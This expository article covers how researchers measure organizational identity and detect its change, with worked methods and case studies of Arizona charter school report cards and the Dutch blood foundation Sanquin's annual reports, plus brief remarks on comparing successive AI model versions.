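# Measuring organizational identity and detecting when it changes

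## What organizational identity is and what measuring it requires

Organizational identity is what an organization's members and leaders consider central, distinctive and enduring about it, or their answer to the question "who are we?" Management researchers have used the concept to explain how organizations choose strategies, why members fight over budgets and mergers, and how people react when outsiders attack their employer. They measure it by reading mission statements and annual reports and by surveying and interviewing members. A related problem has come up with AI models. Developers keep replacing them, and people who rely on a model may want to know whether its successor will describe itself and behave as the old one did.

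The organization theorists Stuart Albert and David Whetten introduced the concept of organizational identity in a 1985 book chapter. According to *How do i know who you think you are?*, Ravasi and Canato's (2013) review of the field's research methods, the idea came from a dispute at the theorists' own university. A small cut to one programme's budget had escalated into a highly emotional debate about what the organization essentially was, which the amount of money could hardly explain. Psychologists already used identity to explain a person's sense of continuity. Albert and Whetten proposed that the concept also applies to organizations, and that it explains why certain features matter so much to members when change threatens them.

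In the 1985 definition, a central feature is one that members regard as essential to what the organization is, a distinctive feature sets it apart from comparable organizations, and an enduring feature ties it to its past. Foreman and Whetten argue in a later theoretical paper, *The Identity Paradox and an Expanded Framework of Organizational Identity*, that identity always involves likeness as well as difference. A credit union, for example, is recognizable both as a credit union and as this particular one. They apply the same pair of comparisons to time, so that an organization is like and unlike other organizations, and like and unlike earlier versions of itself. They point out that the 1985 definition leaves out two of these four comparisons. "Distinctive" plainly covers difference from others and "enduring" covers likeness to the past, so the missing two would be likeness to others and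 difference from one's own past, the second of which is needed to detect change.

"Enduring" is the most disputed word in the definition. Gioia, Schultz and Corley (2000), in *Organizational identity, image, and adaptive instability*, argued that identity and outside image keep reshaping each other, which makes identity relatively fluid, and that this fluidity helps organizations adapt. The dispute matters for measurement because, if identity must strictly endure, a feature that vanishes after five years was never part of it, and no instrument could detect a change of identity, only an earlier mistake about it. Few researchers now accept that consequence. Van Rekom, Corley and Ravasi (2008), in *Extending and Advancing Theories of Organizational Identity*, treat it as settled that identities can change, and describe a field that has moved on to studying how members reconcile conflicting demands.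 A milder reading of the definition avoids the problem by requiring only that members believe certain features are lasting, a belief that can turn out to be wrong.

### Several quantities under one name

Later writers disagree about what sort of thing the 1985 chapter defined. *Stuart Albert*, a page introducing the chapter on the podcast Talking About Organizations, presents identity as the sum of three types of claims. Oliver and Roos (2003), in *Studying Organization Identity Empirically*, quote the definition as what "members believe" about their organization. An identity claim is a public or internal statement of what the organization is, while an identity belief is what a member thinks it is, stated or not. The difference matters because the two can conflict. For example, the director of a hospital may announce in a speech that it is first of all a teaching hospital, while a nurse who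 has not seen a student in months privately thinks otherwise.

Researchers can collect claims directly, but they have to infer beliefs, usually from other claims. Ravasi and Canato regard this as a real burden on anyone who separates the two. They draw on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who described people as constantly managing the impression they make on an audience. Managers may tell investors something different from what they tell each other in private, and they may also manage the impression they make on an interviewer.

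An organization's projected identity is what it claims about itself in official communications, mostly to outsiders. Perceived identity is one member's view of the organization. Some researchers study narratives, the stories people tell that connect an organization's features to events. One study in the review examined nostalgia in the stories told at a Turkish vocational college. Other researchers have studied desired future identity, which is what leaders want the organization to become. Dennis Gioia and James Thomas studied strategic change at a large American university and observed that such an aspiration shaped the managers' plans.

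These quantities can change independently. A new chief executive can quickly rewrite the projected identity without changing any member's beliefs. A difference between an old annual report and a new staff survey is not evidence of change, because the two measure different things. Ravasi and Canato suggest that researchers reporting results replace the phrase "organizational identity" with beliefs, claims, narratives or aspirations, and name the people who hold them. This advice seems sound and would have prevented some confusion in the field.

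Identification is how strongly a member feels attached to the organization, which is different from the organization's identity. A person can describe an organization accurately and want nothing to do with it. One study in the review, on the National Rifle Association, dealt with this kind of rejection. Identity and identification influence each other, and members tend to feel more attached when they see the organization's identity as coherent with their own values. But falling attachment in a staff survey does not by itself show that the organization's identity has changed.

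Culture is the broader set of norms, beliefs and artefacts in an organization, most of which nobody mentions when explaining what the organization is. Elements of culture become part of its identity when members consciously use them to say what makes the organization different from others like it. Some authors use "image" to mean the views that outsiders actually hold, while others, as Oliver and Roos report, use it to mean what members believe outsiders see as distinctive. A careless questionnaire could easily measure this second kind of image instead of identity, because both are held by members.

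### How researchers have gone about it

Ravasi and Canato reviewed 33 empirical articles published between 1985 and 2011, which they found by searching leading management journals for the term "organizational identity" in titles and abstracts and then following up the bibliographies. They wanted examples of good practice, so their collection contains studies that had passed demanding reviewers and leaves out failed attempts. In the 1990s, most researchers came upon identity by accident. Jane Dutton and Janet Dukerich, for instance, set out to learn how the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey chose which issues to attend to, and repeatedly found that members' ideas of what the organization was helped explain those choices. From 2000 to 2002, researchers mainly used members' perceptions to predict attachment and other behaviour. After that, they began to study identity and its changes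 in their own right.

Most of the 33 articles follow one of five methods.

| Method | What researchers collect | What they try to capture | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Ratings of a closed list of features, which they draw up after preliminary interviews | Perceived identity | Many beliefs lie below the threshold of awareness |
| Extended metaphor analysis | Ratings of traits typical of two contrasting kinds of organization | The relative weight of two identities in one organization | The questions have to reflect the core traits of both kinds |
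| Grounded-theory building | Interviews, usually 25 to 35 per case, and archives | Beliefs and claims | Telling evidence of beliefs from evidence of claims |
| Ethnography | Observation over a long stay, interviews, archives | Beliefs, claims and narratives in use | Convincing readers of the interpretation |
| Narrative analysis | Speeches, websites, messages to shareholders | Narratives | Organizing a large body of text |

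Extended metaphor analysis goes back to Albert and Whetten, who compared the university with a church and with a business. A church has a normative identity, built on ideals and a sense of calling, while a business has a utilitarian one, built on efficiency and economic return. In grounded-theory building, researchers code their interviews step by step and derive a theory from the codes, rather than starting with a hypothesis and testing it as a survey researcher would.

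According to the review's appendix, only six of the 33 articles rely wholly or partly on a survey. Content analysis, which turns text into data by coding or counting its parts under fixed rules, is not one of the five methods. It appears in the appendix once, alongside grounded-theory building, in a study of a digital photography company. So the kinds of evidence that are easiest to count were fairly uncommon in the leading journals up to 2011.

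Oliver and Roos had reviewed 11 empirical studies a decade earlier and were less satisfied with them. Nearly all relied on individual informants to describe something collective, and most produced a list of attributes. Dutton and Dukerich's study found six for the Port Authority, including professionalism and a "can-do mentality", while a survey of 1,504 physicians used 37. Oliver and Roos object that such phrases lose their meaning out of context, and that outside researchers often choose the categories instead of members. Their objection is fair, but a list is useful for detecting change because a second researcher can use it again ten years later. It is much harder to repeat a narrative interpretation later and know that the interpreter has not changed.

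Some of these studies used evidence other than people's answers to questions. One sorted the restaurants of about 600 French chefs into classical and nouvelle cuisine, using the three signature dishes that the Michelin guide listed for each chef. Another, in a hospital rehabilitation unit, distinguished a rehabilitation identity from an acute-care identity partly by what the staff wore. *Operational Measures of Organizational Identity* (van Rekom and van Riel, 2000) describes the main division among existing methods as one between members' direct perceptions and more indirect measures. It suggests bridging the two by studying how what members do relates to how they see their organization. A self-report is what people say about themselves when asked, while a conduct measure comes from what they do in a task. The dishes on a menu are closer to conduct, but the researcher still has to argue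 that they reveal what the chef takes the restaurant to be.

### Three questions the review found unsettled

Researchers do not agree on what counts as evidence of an organization's identity. In their 2013 review, Ravasi and Canato describe a study that one of them had submitted to a journal, in which informants spontaneously spoke of their organization's "identity". A reviewer objected that this might not really be its identity. The objection assumes that identity exists independently of what members say and think, a view that Ravasi and Canato report few researchers now openly hold. On the opposite view, that people construct identity by talking about it, almost any sentence about the organization might count as evidence, including a statement of how many employees it has.

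Researchers have tried several rules for narrowing this down. Some look for labels that place the organization in a category, like the "spaghetti organization" in a study of a Danish hearing aid producer. Others look for words such as "essence" or "core values". Whetten proposed that a genuine identity claim should be backed by irreversible commitments, such as strategic investments or policies that bind members to it. His rule is the strictest and probably the best protection against mistaking public relations for identity, but it presupposes objective facts about what is central to an organization, which many of his colleagues deny. For detecting change, the choice of rule may matter less than applying the same one at both dates.

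Researchers also disagree about whose view counts. Some study only top managers, reasoning that managers' beliefs shape strategy. Others include people at lower ranks or study only those involved in a particular event. In a study of a strike at the Atlanta Symphony Orchestra, Mary Ann Glynn found a normative identity centered on artistic excellence and a utilitarian one centered on fiscal solvency. People tended to make the claims that enhanced their own role, so a researcher who had spoken to only one side would presumably have described the orchestra's identity differently.

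After choosing informants, a researcher still has to infer a property of the organization from many individual views, and there is no accepted rule for how many members must agree before a feature counts as part of the organization's identity.

### Reliability, validity and retest variation

Suppose five nurses rate, from 1 to 7, how far their hospital resembles a business. In March they answer 4, 5, 3, 6 and 4, a mean of 4.4. In April, with nothing at the hospital changed, they answer 5, 4, 3, 6 and 5, a mean of 4.6. The difference between two measurements of the same thing when nothing has changed is called retest variation. Here it is only 0.2 for the mean, because three nurses moved by a full point but not all in the same direction. In May the hospital merges with another, and in June the mean is 4.8. This is another rise of 0.2, the same as before the merger, so the survey gives no reason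 to think that the merger altered the nurses' view. A June mean of 6.4 would be stronger evidence of a change. Even then, five people and a single retest are too few to show how much the mean can vary by chance, and a careful researcher would want several retests before the merger.

A measure is reliable to the extent that repeated measurements agree when the thing being measured has not changed. People who count the word "community" in a company's annual report by the same rule will get the same number, so recounts of the same report are almost perfectly reliable. Comparing two of the company's documents from the same year would give a better idea of retest variation, because the company could have issued a somewhat different report that year with the same identity. A measure is valid if it measures what its user says it measures. The word count may be a poor measure of identity beliefs,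 because it can rise when the company hires a new communications agency. A measure can also lose validity over time if a word on a questionnaire comes to mean something else to respondents, a problem called gamma change.

The same precautions apply to AI models. A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Its weights are the numbers that determine its responses, and a model version is one trained release with its own fixed weights. Developers first train a model to predict text from a very large collection of writing. In post-training, they train it further on example conversations and judgements of its answers, which gives it much of its manner and apparent values. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer, or a business using the model, places before a conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It can change the model's answers without changing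 the weights, so a researcher comparing two versions has to hold it constant. Otherwise, they may mistake the effect of a reworded instruction for a difference between the models. Models also show retest variation, because they commonly choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question in different ways. This variation is easier to estimate than with nurses, because a researcher can ask the same version a question a hundred times in separate conversations.

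### A changed thing or another thing

Philosophers also use "identity" to mean sameness, which is easy to confuse with its meaning in management studies. Two copies of a book are qualitatively identical because they have the same features, but they are numerically distinct because they are two objects. A woman of fifty is numerically the same person as the child she once was, though qualitatively very different. Similarly, a bank that closes its branches and moves online has changed qualitatively but is still the same bank, at least for its creditors. When two hospitals merge, people can reasonably disagree about whether the result is a new hospital or the larger of the old ones under another name.

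Surveys, interviews and content analysis measure only qualitative change, not whether an organization is numerically the same one. Matching scores before and after a hospital merger would show that certain features had persisted, but a perfect copy of the old hospital would produce the same scores, and a single hospital could produce very different scores over time. For many practical purposes, the law settles numerical identity through registration and contracts. Qualitative identity can be studied even after an organization has ceased to exist. Van Rekom and colleagues introduce an essay on one such organization, whose former members tried to keep its identity alive, and a researcher could still have surveyed them about what was central to it. A successor AI model has different weights from the start, and a questionnaire can at most show how closely its answers resemble those of the version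 it replaced.

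## Mission statements: the case of Arizona's charter schools

A mission statement is a short official text in which an organization states its purpose and, often, what sets it apart. Most organizations publish one, so it is probably the easiest evidence of projected identity to obtain. Brayden King, Elisabeth Clemens and Melissa Fry used such statements in *Identity Realization and Organizational Forms* (2011), a study of the early years of Arizona's charter schools.

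In 1994, the Arizona legislature authorized charter schools, which receive public money but are exempt from most of the rules for ordinary public schools. According to the Kellogg School's *The search for identity* (2010), the money went to public, nonprofit, for-profit and existing private schools, which had to follow few regulations beyond those on civil rights, health and safety, and testing. The legislature wanted the new schools to teach in unconventional ways and deliberately did not specify how. Parents could therefore learn very little from the name "charter school", and founders had to work out what kind of school they were running.

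### From report cards to codes

King and his colleagues analysed the online "report cards" that the schools issued between 1996 and 2001. According to Kellogg Insight's *On the Origin of Schools* (2010), lawmakers required each school to summarize its mission, distinctive qualities and test results in its report card. A report card is therefore somewhat broader than a mission statement. The report cards were a good choice of text because every school answered the same questions, whereas mission statements collected from websites may range from one sentence to three pages. But a school that has to list distinctive qualities will list some, even if its founders had never thought about the matter. Schools also weren't asked what was enduring, and a researcher can judge that only by comparing a school's report cards from different years.

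The researcher next chooses whether to count single words, classify sentences or judge the document as a whole. The Arizona team coded identity elements, meaning features that a school claimed for itself, regardless of how many words each claim took. In *Content analysis PDW*, a set of workshop slides on the method, King (2012) divides these elements into substantive themes, resources and services, and target populations. For example, Alternative Computerized Education Charter High School in Tucson helped high school dropouts finish school with a self-paced, computer-assisted programme. A coder might record self-paced learning as a theme, computer-assisted instruction as a resource and former dropouts as the target population.

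King advises researchers to take their categories from theory and to develop good routines for coding by hand. In practice, researchers usually draft the categories, try them on a few dozen texts and write a rule for every doubtful case. For example, they can decide either way on whether "we welcome all learners" names a target population, as long as the coders always give the same answer. The rules go into a codebook that other researchers can use. The supplement to *Engaged or Obedient?*, a study of a random sample of charter schools from a national directory for 2019–2020, includes such a codebook.

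Two people then code the same texts separately and compare their results. Suppose they read 100 report cards and decide whether each names struggling students as a target population. Both say yes to 20 cards and both say no to 65, so they agree on 85%. This figure overstates how reliable the coding is, because two people who mostly answered "no" at random would also agree often. If the first coder says yes to 30 cards in all and the second to 25, they would by chance both say yes to 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of the cards and both say no to 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%, which makes 60% agreement. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625. Many researchers would want a higher value, and would rewrite the coding rule and try again.

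A high kappa shows that the coding is reliable, though two coders who learned from the same codebook can share its mistakes. If different pairs of coders read the cards from 1996 and 2001, an apparent change between those years may be due to a difference between the pairs. It is safer to hide the dates, shuffle the cards and give them all to the same coders.

### Clusters of identity elements

The team used stochastic blockmodelling, a method from network analysis, to find out which elements went together. In the simplest version, the researcher draws a line between two elements if schools tend to claim both. In the model, each element belongs to a hidden group, or block, and the chance of a line between two elements depends only on their blocks. A computer then searches for the grouping that makes the observed lines most probable.

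Suppose housing help, child care and counselling form one block of elements, and music, painting and student-led projects form another. There are then six possible lines within the blocks and nine between them. If five of the six lines within blocks exist but only one of the nine between them, the grouping fits well, because schools that offer housing help also tend to offer counselling and seldom emphasize painting. If a later year has all six lines within the blocks and none between them, the clusters have become sharper.

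King reports two main clusters in the Arizona data, "family and social programs" and "creative and alternative learning". A third cluster consisted of elements that schools could add to either identity. Over the years, the elements became more clustered and the clusters more coherent. King, Clemens and Fry conclude that one label for a type of organization can cover several combinations of identity elements. *Patchwork of Identities*, another paper on charter schools, builds on this approach and likewise doesn't assume that the legal category has one dominant identity.

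Some of the classifications are debatable. Kellogg Insight puts the computerized high school for dropouts in the cluster of schools that offered extra social services, although its teaching method sounds like alternative learning. Presumably the classification was based on the students it served, so a coding scheme without target populations might have classified it differently. Other schools are easier to classify. Kellogg Insight's examples of the alternative learning cluster include a Phoenix academy that combined classwork with football and a Tucson middle school where children planned their finances in mathematics and science classes.

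In a second analysis, the team used regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once, to explain how closely schools adhered to a particular cluster. Schools in the same area tended to converge on similar models, except where the district had earlier experience with alternatives. Charter schools were more varied in districts that had set up magnet schools (public schools with special programmes meant to attract students from elsewhere) than in demographically similar districts without them. King suggests that educators in the districts with magnet schools had learned how to create alternatives. This is plausible, though those districts may also have differed in ways that the regression didn't capture.

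Schools rarely dropped core parts of their identity, even as their goals became more focused, and this is the finding most relevant to detecting change. King had expected more schools to begin with no clear idea of what they were doing. The result counts against the view of some organizational sociologists that identities emerge gradually. However, the evidence is weaker than it may seem, because a school's identity would also look stable if an administrator pasted last year's text into this year's form.

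The sharpening of the clusters doesn't show that individual schools changed either. For example, four of ten schools in 1996 might mix elements from both main clusters. If thirty more schools opened by 2001, all with typical combinations, the share of mixed schools would fall from 40% to 10% even though no school had changed its mission statement. A researcher has to follow a school over time to detect a change in its identity.

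### Counting words from a list

A computer can count words in thousands of texts in seconds, much faster than people can code them by hand. *Dual identities in social ventures* (Moss, Short and colleagues, 2011) used computer-assisted content analysis to study the mission statements of social ventures, organizations that pursue a social purpose by entrepreneurial means. The ventures had all won recognition from the magazine Fast Company or from the Skoll Foundation, which supports social entrepreneurs. The researchers looked for a normative identity, which they describe as social and people oriented, and a utilitarian one, which they describe as entrepreneurial and product oriented.

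In a dictionary-based count, the researcher lists words for each identity, and a program counts how often they occur and divides by the length of the text. For example, an invented mission statement of twenty words might read, "We design affordable solar lamps and sell them through local entrepreneurs so that every rural family can live in dignity." If the utilitarian list contains "sell" and "entrepreneur" and the normative list contains "family" and "dignity", the statement scores 10% on each, provided that the program recognizes plurals. Separate counts suit organizations with two identities because a venture can score high on both. A single scale from normative to utilitarian would place that venture in the middle, along with organizations that score low on both.

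Researchers don't have to check agreement between coders here, because the judgement is made when choosing the words for the list. Counting "community" as normative would also count "the investment community", and "we are not in this for profit" adds a point to the utilitarian score. A careful researcher asks several people to judge the candidate words separately, keeps those they agree on and then reads a sample of the matches in context. The texts are also so short that changing one word can have a large effect on a score. If the lamp company replaced "dignity" with "comfort", its normative score would fall by half.

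Moss and colleagues found that the award-winning ventures had both normative and utilitarian identities. Compared with fast-growing companies from the Inc. 500, a magazine ranking of private American businesses, the ventures had a stronger normative identity and an equivalent utilitarian one. The comparison makes the result more informative, since almost every mission statement probably contains some normative language. But the award judges were looking for organizations that combined a social purpose with enterprise, so the two identities may be more balanced in this sample than in social ventures generally.

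Researchers have since applied computer-aided text analysis on a much larger scale. *The nature and origins of social venture mission* covers more than 50,000 new American nonprofit ventures, too many to code by hand. It relates the moral language of their missions to the political ideology of their founders, using voter registration data from 17 states and Washington, D.C. But the Arizona method can reveal combinations the researchers hadn't thought of, whereas a dictionary detects only the identities for which someone has written a word list.

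### How far apart two texts are

Researchers commonly use cosine similarity to compare texts. It directly measures how similar two particular texts are, which blockmodels and dictionary scores don't. The researcher first makes a document-term matrix, a table with a row for each text and a column for each word. The word counts in a row define an arrow, and cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It equals 1 if the texts use the counted words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none of them. Length doesn't matter, because pasting a text in twice doesn't change the direction of its arrow.

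Here are the counts of four words in two versions of an invented school's mission statement.

| Word | Old statement | New statement |
|---|---|---|
| students | 3 | 1 |
| community | 2 | 2 |
| pupils | 0 | 2 |
| arts | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying the two counts for each word and adding the products gives 3×1 + 2×2 + 0×2 + 1×1 = 8. The first arrow's length is √(3² + 2² + 0² + 1²) = √14, or about 3.74, and the second's is √(1² + 2² + 2² + 1²) = √10, or about 3.16. The cosine similarity is 8 / (3.74 × 3.16), or about 0.68.

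The similarity is only 0.68 because the new version replaces "students" with "pupils" in two places. The two words mean the same thing here, and if a researcher counts them as one word, both versions become (3, 2, 1) and the similarity is exactly 1. A researcher who counts them separately might wrongly conclude that the school has changed considerably.

The opposite error, missing a real change, is harder to notice. Suppose the school moves online and keeps its old mission statement. "Community" used to mean the neighbourhood around the building, and now it means families across the state who log in every morning. The word counts are (3, 2, 0, 1) both times, so the cosine similarity is 1. This is gamma change in a text instead of a questionnaire. Cosine similarity also ignores word order, so "students before profit" and "profit before students" have a similarity of 1.

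Word embeddings can help with synonyms. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers learned from a large collection of text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. The research notebook for *Charter school identities and outcomes in the accountability era* loads tools for both embeddings and cosine similarity. But a standard embedding gives "community" the same numbers in both statements, so it would not show the school's move online. A researcher could train a separate embedding for each period, but one school's mission statements contain far too little text for that.

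Even without these errors, a researcher has to compare 0.68 with the retest variation. If brochures that a school wrote in the same year typically score 0.7 against each other, a score of 0.68 between years is unremarkable.

### Which statements count as identity claims

All these methods treat every coded feature or listed word as evidence of identity, but much of what organizations write about themselves is too vague to count. Whetten's test, that a genuine claim should be backed by irreversible commitments, comes from guidelines he proposed in 2006. Ravasi and Canato explain that he was building on Philip Selznick, who wrote in the 1950s about an organization's "character", a core set of values that show in such commitments.

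Suppose a school's report card contains the phrases "nurturing every child's potential" and "learning through the performing arts". To apply the test, a researcher would look at the school's budget, staff contracts, building and admission rules, and ask how difficult it would be to abandon each claim. If the school has built a theatre and hired four musicians, the second claim would be difficult to abandon, but it is hard to think of any decision that would contradict the first. Since even a theatre can be sold, and hardly anything is strictly irreversible, it seems more sensible to grade claims by how difficult they are to reverse than to sort them into genuine and false.

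The test fits the Arizona schools less well than it might fit an old university. A school in its first year has made few commitments, so a researcher using the test could conclude that it has no identity yet, although its founders may know exactly what they want it to be. Commitments also tend to outlast the beliefs behind them. The theatre will still be standing years after the staff have lost interest in the arts, so the test would detect the change late, though it can show that the school's claim once had substance.

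### What mission statements miss

Much of the wording in mission statements is borrowed. King, Clemens and Fry found that schools formed their identities partly through mimicry, and a founder who copies a phrase from a successful school nearby may or may not adopt the idea behind it. Similar mission statements are therefore weak evidence that the schools themselves are similar. Ravasi and Canato are also concerned that the popularity of identity in books for practitioners may lead managers to think and act in terms of identity more than they otherwise would. A head teacher who has encountered these ideas may write a new mission statement even if the school's identity has not changed.

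Mission statements also have few authors. The people who organized Arizona's charter schools included teachers, social workers, parents and people from child care and vocational training. A statement that two of them drafted is weak evidence of what the staff believed five years later. The organizers also had a reason to make their schools sound distinctive, because charter schools competed for students and a school that described itself as much like others nearby would have had trouble filling its classrooms.

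Organizations seldom revise their mission statements, and a revision often follows an event such as the arrival of a new leader. A school may change gradually for ten years while its statement stays the same, then rewrite the statement all at once, so the date of the revision can be a poor guide to when the identity changed. Annual reports are more useful for following one organization over time because organizations have to write them every year.

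Mission statements also provide no direct evidence of belief or practice. A school can describe itself as a place where children learn through music for years after its last music teacher has left. To find out whether it still teaches that way, a researcher would need to see a timetable or sit in on some lessons. The same caution applies to the documents in which AI developers describe how their models should behave.

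One can reply that a public claim that binds an organization is itself part of the organization's identity. A charter is an agreement with a public authority, and Arizona's charter schools had to state from the outset how they would differ from earlier public schools. Parents chose a school partly because of these statements and could complain if the school did something else. On this view, a public commitment to teaching former dropouts is part of a school's identity, even if half the teachers privately wish it were not.

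The reply is convincing for claims that someone can enforce or that would be damaging to withdraw, which are largely the claims that pass Whetten's test. If the high school in Tucson deleted the mention of former dropouts from its report card and began to turn them away, its identity would have changed in an important respect, whatever its teachers believed. The reply is much less convincing for a phrase like "excellence in education", because no parent could hold a school to it and the school could drop it without anyone noticing.

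## Annual reports: the Dutch blood supply foundation from 1998 to 2016

An annual report is an organization's official account of its past year, and usually covers its financial results, what it did and why. *How to Nail the Multiple Identities of an Organization?* (Heckert, Boumans and Vliegenthart, 2019) analysed all the annual reports of Sanquin, the Dutch blood supply foundation, from its creation in 1998 to 2016.

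Sanquin suits the method because it combines two activities that most people would expect in separate organizations. It collects blood from unpaid volunteers on a nonprofit basis, under a mandate from the Dutch health minister. It also makes medicines from blood plasma, sells them on a competitive international market and manufactures for other companies under contract. Its reports are therefore likely to contain both normative content, which Heckert and his colleagues call "ideological", and utilitarian content. Its turnover is an independent sign of change. In 1998, about two thirds came from public activities and one third from commercial ones, and by 2016 these proportions had reversed. Few organizations show such a clear change, so a method that works here may still fail on one whose two sides are harder to separate.

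### From interviews to a codebook

The team took general traits of the two identities from the academic literature and refined them using Heckert's earlier interviews with Sanquin's staff. The normative indicators included altruism, a social attitude, concern for people and attention to patients' health. The utilitarian ones included commercial goals, a business-like attitude, attention to processes and references to donors as producers of raw material. For example, "thousands of people gave blood this year so that others could live" and "plasma intake rose by 4%" could refer to the same donors, but only the first describes them as people with a motive.

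Four students coded whether each indicator was present in each passage, and they agreed well on nearly all the indicators. They read the main text of the reports and left out the appendices and the supervisory board's chapter. Sanquin changed what its reports included several times, sometimes adding a social, scientific or financial report, so only the main text was comparable across all 19 years. For most analyses, the team combined the paragraphs of each chapter into one unit.

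They then used factor analysis, which finds groups of indicators that tend to occur in the same texts. One group consisted of a social attitude, healthcare, patients' health and concern for people, and the other of processes, commercial goals and a business-like attitude. Commercial goals and concern for people hardly correlated (−0.08), so texts with more of one did not have noticeably less of the other. This supports giving each identity its own score, as Moss and colleagues did with social ventures.

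Both groups of indicators have weaknesses. Staff had described healthcare as common to all of Sanquin, but the analysis placed it in the normative group. References to processes are an even more doubtful sign of a utilitarian identity, because any blood bank has to explain how it collects, tests and delivers blood. In the Sanquin reports, processes correlated with commercial goals (0.57) but also with healthcare (0.45). Cronbach's alpha, which shows how consistently several indicators measure one thing, was 0.65 for the normative group and 0.56 for the utilitarian one, below the 0.7 that researchers usually want. Heckert and his colleagues reply that a short text deals with only one or two subjects, so its indicators can't all occur together as answers to a questionnaire might. This is a fair defence, though they too advise caution about the utilitarian score.

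### Volume and prominence

The team measured volume as the share of texts that contained each identity. They measured prominence by comparing three kinds of text, since readers notice a highlighted quotation more easily than a sentence in the middle of a chapter.

| Kind of text | Number of texts | Normative identity present | Utilitarian identity present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted quotation | 120 | 51.7% | 4.2% |
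| Short separate text | 119 | 58.8% | 8.4% |
| Article | 220 | 57.3% | 31.4% |
| All | 459 | 56.2% | 18.3% |

The normative identity was about three times as common as the utilitarian identity overall, but the ratio ranged from less than 2 to 1 in the articles to about 12 to 1 in the highlighted quotations. The articles' greater length is unlikely to fully explain why they contained more utilitarian content, because the normative identity was no more common in articles than in short texts. Whoever chose the quotations apparently preferred ones about donors and patients to ones about contracts and costs. Heckert and his colleagues give the difference between kinds of text little weight because a statistical test showed that the kind of text was a weak predictor of utilitarian content. Still, someone who only skimmed the reports would rarely have seen the utilitarian identity, which appeared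 in just five of the 120 quotations.

The overall ratio also depends on the scoring, which counts each text once for an identity, however many references it contains. Adding up the average number of references per text instead gives 2.34 for the three utilitarian indicators and 1.98 for the four normative ones. References to processes, at 1.9 per text, make up most of the utilitarian total. The researchers describe this indicator as omnipresent, which is hard to reconcile with their finding the utilitarian identity in fewer than a fifth of the texts. They also report average scores of 1.53 for the normative identity and 0.49 for the utilitarian one, which don't obviously follow from the averages for the indicators. The finding that normative content dominated the reports may therefore depend heavily on how the team handled processes.

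### The yearly series

For the analysis over time, Heckert and his colleagues left out the highlighted quotations and used the remaining 339 texts. Both identities became more common over the years, but the year explained only 6% of the variation in the utilitarian identity and 10% in the normative one, and they conclude that there was no robust trend. The normative identity was more common than the utilitarian one in every year except 2014, and the gap grew between 2001 and 2013. Both identities followed roughly the same pattern, with three peaks each, the last between 2013 and 2015.

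The utilitarian identity had by far its largest peak in 2014. In *How Do Media Portray Multiple Identity Organizations?*, a later study of press coverage, Heckert, Boumans and Vliegenthart (2021) give its share as 67% in that year's report, against an average of 22% in the other years. They also write that utilitarian traits had become less prominent over time, which contradicts the rise in their original analysis.

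The 339 texts amount to about 18 a year, so a single text can move a yearly figure by more than five percentage points. If nothing changed at Sanquin and each of 18 texts had a 22% chance of containing utilitarian content, the yearly share would still typically differ from 22% by about 10 points by chance. Many of the smaller rises and falls in the series could therefore be retest variation. A share of 67% means about 12 texts out of 18 instead of four, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The texts in a report aren't independent, though, because one editor may shape all of them, and an editor who favors business language could produce a peak without any change in the organization.

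### What staff and journalists saw

In Heckert's earlier case study, Sanquin's staff unanimously reported that the utilitarian identity had grown fast at the expense of the normative one between 2013 and 2016, and they experienced this as a lasting shift. In the annual reports, however, the utilitarian identity overtook the normative one only in 2014, and the normative one peaked again soon afterwards. Heckert and colleagues conclude that Sanquin emphasized its normative identity more strongly in its reports than its members perceived it.

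Their evidence is stronger on the direction of change than on the level. The researchers had no yearly survey to compare with the yearly reports, and they recommend collecting more quantitative data on perceived identity. Even with such a survey, the numbers would not be directly comparable, because an employee who thinks Sanquin has become half commercial isn't predicting that half of its annual report will be about commerce.

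Some indicators even point the other way, with the reports less normative than the staff's own descriptions. Altruism was a central theme in the interviews, but coders found only 0.02 references to it per text in the reports. Staff rarely mentioned processes, which appeared throughout the reports. Heckert and his colleagues suggest that employees valued altruism and felt it was under threat, but may not have regarded it as a feature of the organization. This is plausible, but a researcher could explain away almost any awkward interview answer in the same way.

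Heckert and colleagues also studied 1,025 newspaper articles from 1998 to 2019. They found that journalists wrote about a change of identity at Sanquin only between 2007 and 2009, and always as a move from normative to utilitarian. In 2007, Sanquin had begun producing an expensive medicine for the American pharmaceutical industry, and a new association of blood donors was protesting against the pay of Sanquin's executives. Heckert's dissertation, *Balancing multiple organizational identities* (2022), adds that the press generally described Sanquin with fewer normative and more utilitarian traits than Sanquin used in its own communication.

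So turnover, staff and journalists all indicate a move towards the utilitarian identity, although the timing differs between them. In the annual reports, however, the normative identity's lead was growing while journalists were describing the opposite change. A researcher who used only the reports would probably have missed the main development of these 19 years or got its direction wrong.

### Leaders, losses and a minister's demands

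Heckert had been a communication manager at Sanquin for more than a decade, close to the presidents of its executive board, and the team used his knowledge to interpret the series. He describes the president from 1998 to 2011 as an "engineer", a cautious man whom many staff called a technocrat. The next president, from 2011 to 2015, was an "entrepreneur" from the international pharmaceutical industry who disliked bureaucracy. His successor was a "diplomat", a former ambassador to China, who soon put the blood donor back into the mission statement.

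The normative identity rose fairly steadily under the engineer, and the utilitarian identity also rose, but at a lower level. Both varied more after he left. The researchers place the utilitarian peak in the entrepreneur's term and a new normative peak after the diplomat's arrival, and they call the association between the presidents' characters and the reports "irrefutable". That is much too strong for three presidents, especially as Heckert characterized them himself and knew how the reports had turned out. The researchers also leave out an interim president in 2014, on the grounds that he deliberately avoided making his mark on the organization. But the utilitarian peak was in the same year, so it is unclear whether the entrepreneur was responsible for that report.

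In 2014, Sanquin's turnover fell sharply and it made its first loss. Heckert and his colleagues suggest that this threat to its existence led it to emphasize its identity more than ever, especially the normative side. This fits 2015 better than 2014, when the utilitarian identity was ahead of the normative one. The loss could just as easily have led to a report full of costs and restructuring, so it doesn't help much in choosing between explanations.

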